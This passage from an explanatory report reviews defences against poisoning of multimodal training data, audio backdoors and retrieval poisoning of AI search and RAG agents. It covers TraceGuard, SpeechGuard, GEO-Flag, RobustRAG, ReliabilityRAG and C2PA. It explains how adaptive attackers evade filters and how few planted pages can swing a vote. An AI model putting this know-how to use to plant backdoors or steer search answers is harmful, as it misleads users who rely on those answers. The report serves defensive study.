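TraceGuard, a filter that Li and colleagues presented in September 2026, looks at the collection as a whole. A single poisoned pair can look normal, but an attack needs enough pairs pushing the model in the same direction, and their shared purpose can leave a pattern. The filter works as follows:

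1. Software uses CLIP to compute embeddings for all the pictures and texts. It doesn't need to train the model that the developer wants to protect.
2. For each pair, it finds the ten most similar pictures and checks whether their texts resemble the pair's own text. It then does the same starting from the ten most similar texts. In *Shadowcast*, an altered photo of Joe Biden may have photos of Donald Trump as its neighbours, while its text has neighbours about Biden.
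3. It looks for phrases that recur in the collection, and tests whether deleting a phrase would make a text fit better with the texts of similar pictures.
4. It turns these measurements into five rankings and counts how many of them place each pair in the most suspicious 10%.
5. It looks for a cut-off that separates pairs with high counts from the rest. If many of the suspects share a phrase that is rare elsewhere, it can select every pair containing that phrase instead, including pairs that the rankings missed. It removes whichever group stands out most clearly.

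The developer doesn't have to know what the attack is or how many pairs the attacker planted. Li and colleagues tried the filter on 19 attack set-ups and compared it with simpler methods, including the caption check:

| Attack | Caption check: poisoned pairs removed | Caption check: clean pairs removed | TraceGuard: poisoned pairs removed | TraceGuard: clean pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.8% |
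| Patch backdoor | 97.4% | 4.6% | 100% | 4.5% |
| *Shadowcast* | 0% | 5.2% | 100% | 7.4% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 4.1% | 91.3% | 4.1% |
| Average of all 19 | 36.5% | 4.6% | 98.4% | 5.4% |

The caption check works well enough against attacks like those of Carlini and Terzis, which give pictures plainly false captions. TraceGuard works much better against attacks that keep the captions plausible. In 13 of the 19 set-ups, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time after training on the filtered data.

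Removing most of the poisoned data sometimes does not weaken an attack. When the TraceGuard defence was tested against the ToxicTextCLIP attack, it found 91.3% of the poisoned pairs, yet the attack's success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, removing every poisoned pair reduced the success rate to 1.55%. A developer who only measures how many poisoned pairs a filter catches could badly overestimate the protection it provides.

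TraceGuard also has trouble with small doses of poison. In tests with the BadCLIP++ attack, it missed the poison at all four rates below 5% of the data. The backdoor by Carlini and Terzis needed only 0.01%. TraceGuard did find several other attacks at the doses their designers had used, so it doesn't always need 5%, but missing small doses is a serious weakness for anyone filtering the open web.

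The method also removes good pairs from collections that contain no poison. It removed 5% to 10% of the pairs from clean collections with a single source and 20% from a clean mixture of sources. In a collection the size of CLIP's, with 400 million pairs, that would be 20 million to 80 million good pairs. Li and colleagues warn that the losses may fall unevenly on different sources and change the make-up of the collection. They timed parts of the method on up to about 600,000 pairs, so its running time at web scale is also uncertain.

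TraceGuard was also tested against attackers who knew how the filter worked. In one attack, using two wordings for the planted text cut the share of poisoned pairs found to 12.67% and raised the success rate after filtering from 1.55% to 16.49%. Evading the filter was less useful with BadCLIP++, because the changes that hid nearly all of the poison also cut the attack's success rate without any defence from 87.4% to 8.07%. That gives some support to the idea behind TraceGuard, that an attack becomes less effective when it hides its shared pattern.

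### Looking for a backdoor after training

If poison gets through, a developer can still examine the finished model. Some methods search for a small change that pushes many inputs towards the same answer, since such a change may be the trigger. This works better for a classifier with ten possible answers than for a chatbot that can write anything. A developer can also train the model further on clean data, which may make the backdoor fade, as it did in Pythia but not in Hu and colleagues' largest agent.

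A defender can also check each input while the model is in use. *SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026) does this for models that recognise spoken commands, using a method first presented at a conference in 2024. It makes several copies of a recording and mixes a different sound into each. This makes an ordinary command hard to recognise, so the model's confidence drops. If the recording contains a trigger, the model's confidence in the attacker's answer tends to stay high.

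The software measures this with entropy:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to command i. If the model gives ten commands equal probability, the entropy is about 3.3. If it gives one command 99% and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, the entropy is about 0.1. The software averages the entropy over the copies and treats the recording as suspicious if the average is too low.

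SpeechGuard then uses a second model to try to remove the trigger instead of rejecting the recording. This second model suppresses selected frequencies at each moment, ideally silencing the trigger and leaving the speech. This depends on the trigger and the speech occupying mostly different frequencies, so it should work well on a whistle and less well on rain, which covers a wide range. It would help little against the attack by Krčo and colleagues, where the trigger is the speaker's own voice. The check also multiplies the computation, because the model has to process every copy of every recording.

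### Blocking and screening search results

Retrieval poisoning doesn't change the model, so the defender has to deal with the pages it retrieves. Zhang and colleagues first tried the bluntest option, blocking Co-STORM, one of the research agents they had attacked, from using eight platforms where the public can post, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia.

This closes the route they exploited, though it misses small forums that aren't on the list and official sites that scammers have hijacked. Co-STORM didn't search for replacements, so the average number of pages it retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The paper's abstract says dropping these pages degrades the reports, but the measured loss was small. A scoring model rated the reports 4.30 out of 5 before and 4.26 after, and a measure of how varied the sources were fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

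The researchers argue that these scores mostly reflect how well the language model writes and barely register the loss of first-hand experience. They may be right, since a report on cancelling an internet contract could read just as well without accounts from people who have tried it, but be less useful. If so, how much blocking harms the reports is unknown, which is a weaker conclusion than the abstract's. They also tested blocking on only one agent.

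A less drastic option is to have a language model check each search result for planted text. Zhang and colleagues calculated that checking only the pages the public can write on would increase an agent's language model calls by 7% to 11%, while checking every page would increase them by 33% to 61%. They didn't report how many planted texts such a check would catch, so their experiments don't rule it out.

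The researchers tested a less resource-intensive filter that measures perplexity to detect unnatural text. This works against attacks that use strings of garbled characters, but it failed here because the planted recommendations were smoother than ordinary forum posts. Discarding odd-sounding text would have kept the advertising and removed real users' posts. Treating smooth text as suspicious instead would rank a planted snippet as more suspicious than an ordinary one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

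Checking the finished report worked no better. The researchers compared each poisoned Co-STORM report with a clean report on the same question and found an average similarity of 0.857. Clean reports on different questions about the same topic scored only 0.723. Adding one product changes the report so little that it still looks normal. Looking up each recommended company separately might work better against invented brands, but a real company with a bad product would pass.

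### Detecting pages written for AI search

A search company could also try to recognise optimized pages before a model reads them. Chu, Leng and colleagues (*GEO-Flag*, 2026) built a benchmark of 3,200 texts to test this. It contains 1,200 ordinary texts, some by people and some written or polished by AI, and 2,000 that the researchers optimized using eight families of methods.

Existing detectors were less effective than their scores suggest. The best scored 0.880 on F1, which combines the share of optimized texts a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A program that flags everything scores 0.770 on the same test. Some detectors were also largely detecting AI writing rather than optimization. Gemini 3.5 Flash found 98.7% of the texts optimized with one blatant method but only 3.7% of those that people had optimized by hand.

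Chu and colleagues therefore trained a detector on pairs of texts. With the settings they used, the quantity that training tries to reduce is:

loss = ordinary classification error + average of max(0, 2 − rise in score after optimization) + average of |change in score after AI polishing|

The middle term penalises the detector unless its score for a text rises by at least 2 when somebody optimises the text. The last term penalises it for reacting when an AI has only corrected the grammar and style. This raised the F1 of one model from 0.862 to 0.944.

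The researchers then ran the detector on 10,095 live pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 8.90% of them, and 16.36% of those last modified in 2026. These figures probably overstate how common optimization is. The benchmark results imply that the detector wrongly flags about 4% of ordinary texts and finds about 92% of optimized ones. If its error rates are the same on live pages, the overall share of optimized pages is nearer 5%, and almost half of the flagged pages are false alarms.

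It also seems to have wrongly flagged about 12% of ordinary AI-written texts in the benchmark, compared with about 1% of human-written ones. Some of the apparent growth since 2024, when the figure was 7.02%, may therefore come from the spread of AI writing. Chu and colleagues call the results estimates, because nobody knows which live pages their owners optimized.

Even a perfect detector of this kind wouldn't identify false claims, because it only looks for signs of optimization. It could flag a hospital's accurate page about asthma and pass a false one that hasn't been optimized. The researchers also checked the sources that flagged pages cited, and rated 69.34% of the citations as hard to verify or from publishers with little accountability. This check could help with a seller who puts a false claim on one website and cites it from another, but it doesn't establish whether the claim is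 true.

### Answering from each page separately

A system can also limit the damage from a bad page without identifying it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence called RobustRAG. The model normally answers the question from each page separately, and software then combines the answers. A planted page can still corrupt the answer based on it, but it can't affect how the model reads the other pages.

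For a multiple-choice question, the software can simply take a vote. Suppose a user asks whether the Tarnwick or its rival, the Harrow, removes more lead. The search returns ten pages, and the model answers "I don't know" for any page that doesn't help:

| Planted pages for the Tarnwick | Honest pages for the Harrow | Pages with no answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | The Harrow wins, 6 to 1 |
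| 3 | 5 | 2 | The Harrow wins, 5 to 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | A tie |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | The Tarnwick wins, 5 to 3 |

The Tarnwick's maker needs a majority of the answers and can get one by planting fewer than half of the pages. This is even easier in a data void, where two planted pages out of three would be enough. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point out that a person who had only those pages couldn't do better. In their tests with ten pages, the guaranteed protection fell to zero once five were planted.

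Below that limit, RobustRAG can offer a guarantee that holds however clever the attacker is, which most defences can't. If the leading answer's margin among the honest pages is greater than the number of planted pages, no planted text can change the winner. Free-form answers are harder to count, so one version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, drops the rare ones, and has the model write a final answer from the rest. On one set of questions, this version was right 71% of the time without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. The researchers could prove that it would stay right on 38% of the questions whatever an attacker wrote on one of the ten pages, a guarantee that ordinary RAG had for none of them.

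The keyword version is weaker when few pages are useful. With the paper's settings for short answers, a keyword survives if it appears in a fifth of the answers or in three of them, whichever is fewer. Two planted pages are therefore enough to keep the word "Tarnwick" when ten pages give answers, and one is enough when five do. The model may still pick the Harrow as the best filter, but a seller who only wants a place in a list of good filters might be satisfied.

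RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. It also reduced the quality of longer texts. With Mistral, a small open model, the quality score for short biographies fell from 78.4 to between 63.4 and 71.2, depending on the version. Questions that require combining facts from several pages are also a problem, because no single page contains the answer. Xiang and colleagues tested models from 2023, and current ones might lose less quality.

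*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), a successor that three of the same researchers helped develop, keeps more of the information. The model again answers from each page separately, and another model looks for answers that contradict each other. The software then finds the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives their full text to the answering model. If two groups are equally large, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked pages, on the grounds that search engines have spent decades fighting spam.

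That preference helps against a new website, which has to build up its rank, but much less against a comment on a popular Reddit thread, which inherits the thread's rank. The method also relies on planted answers contradicting the honest ones, and an answer like "The Tarnwick is good too" doesn't contradict them. Planted pages that agree with one another can also form the largest group, so a majority of planted pages defeats this method as well.

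### Defences that work until the attacker adapts

Researchers have proposed many other ways to protect RAG. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, sorts them by where they act, from the initial search to tracing a bad answer back to its source. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists several that act after a planted text is in the collection, such as rewording the user's question, telling the model to be sceptical, or comparing the texts with what the model learned in training. The last should help with questions about the height of Mount Everest, but it can't help much with questions about a product that came out last week, which are the sort people use AI search for.

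Changing how the software searches can also help. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that adding keyword matching to a search based on embeddings cut one attack's success rate from 38% to 0%, though this comes from only 50 tests, so the true rate could be several per cent. The attacker had tuned the texts only for the embedding search. When the attacker tuned them for both kinds of search, 20% to 44% of the attacks succeeded. PoisonedRAG's texts begin with something close to the user's question, so they would probably rank high in a keyword search too.

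Combining several defences has the same problem. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a three-layer system that reduced the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1% in a collection of 2.68 million passages. The system was less effective against attacks designed with it in mind. Extra layers add much less protection when they can all fail for the same reason. Here, the layers relied on the same retrieved texts, so poison that misled the ranking step could also mislead the step that checked for agreement.

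A defence that lowers an attack's overall success rate can also make the attack succeed on questions where it would otherwise have failed. Suppose an attack works on 40 of 100 questions without a defence and on 10 with one. The defence may have prevented 34 successful attacks and caused 4 new ones, perhaps by discarding an unpoisoned page that had kept the model from giving the attacker's answer. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without poison and with and without a defence, and found that existing defences sometimes introduce the attacker's answer. They also found that the ranking of defences can change with the definition of success, for instance whether an answer must endorse the false claim or only mention it.

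### What a signed picture proves

Publishers can attach a record of where a file came from to pictures, sound and video. The best-known standard is C2PA, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera, editing program or publisher adds a statement about how it made or changed the file, adds a hash of the file, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can then check that the key's holder signed the statement and that nobody has altered the file since.

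A signature could expose someone who swaps a signed picture or passes off an edited one as the original, but it doesn't prove that the picture shows what its caption claims. The Tarnwick's maker could pour brown water into the Harrow, film it with a signing camera, and publish a genuine recording of a rigged test. In the attack by Edemacu and Shokri, the pictures are real and only the captions are false, so a signature would remain valid.

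A missing record proves even less, because many genuine pictures never had one and websites can strip it out when they process an upload. A developer who trained only on signed files would have to give up most of the pictures on the web. An AI search product that trusted signed files too readily would give an advantage to anyone who made deceptive pictures with a camera that signs its files.

### Moderators and rules

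Moderators can remove a planted comment before a search engine copies it. Some of the online communities that reported such spam after the Cornell study changed their moderation practices. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether the changes helped, or how long planted comments usually survive. They cite research on Reddit that found well-organised communities policed misinformation much more actively, while others kept voting unreliable posts up; a spammer can choose to post in those less organised communities. Moderation also falls largely on volunteers, who have to tell a paid recommendation from an honest one that may use the same words.

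A search company can act against many pages at once. Google changed its spam policy in May 2026, but a policy affects only the pages that Google can identify. Identifying them seems difficult even for software trained to do so, judging by the detector that Chu and colleagues built. Honest sites would also lose readers if Google wrongly demoted their pages.

Regulators can target the GEO vendors that China's consumer-rights gala exposed in March 2026 more easily than they can target anonymous commenters. A vendor has to advertise, charge money and keep clients, so an authority can find it. Punishing vendors might stop the mass production of fake reviews, but sellers could still write the pages themselves, and Thomas Germain needed only 20 minutes to write his.

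To find out whether a rule works, researchers could ask the same AI search products the same questions before and after it takes effect, including some the rule doesn't cover. Without those questions for comparison, a drop in planted answers could be due to a new model, or to news reports that filled the data void, rather than to the rule.
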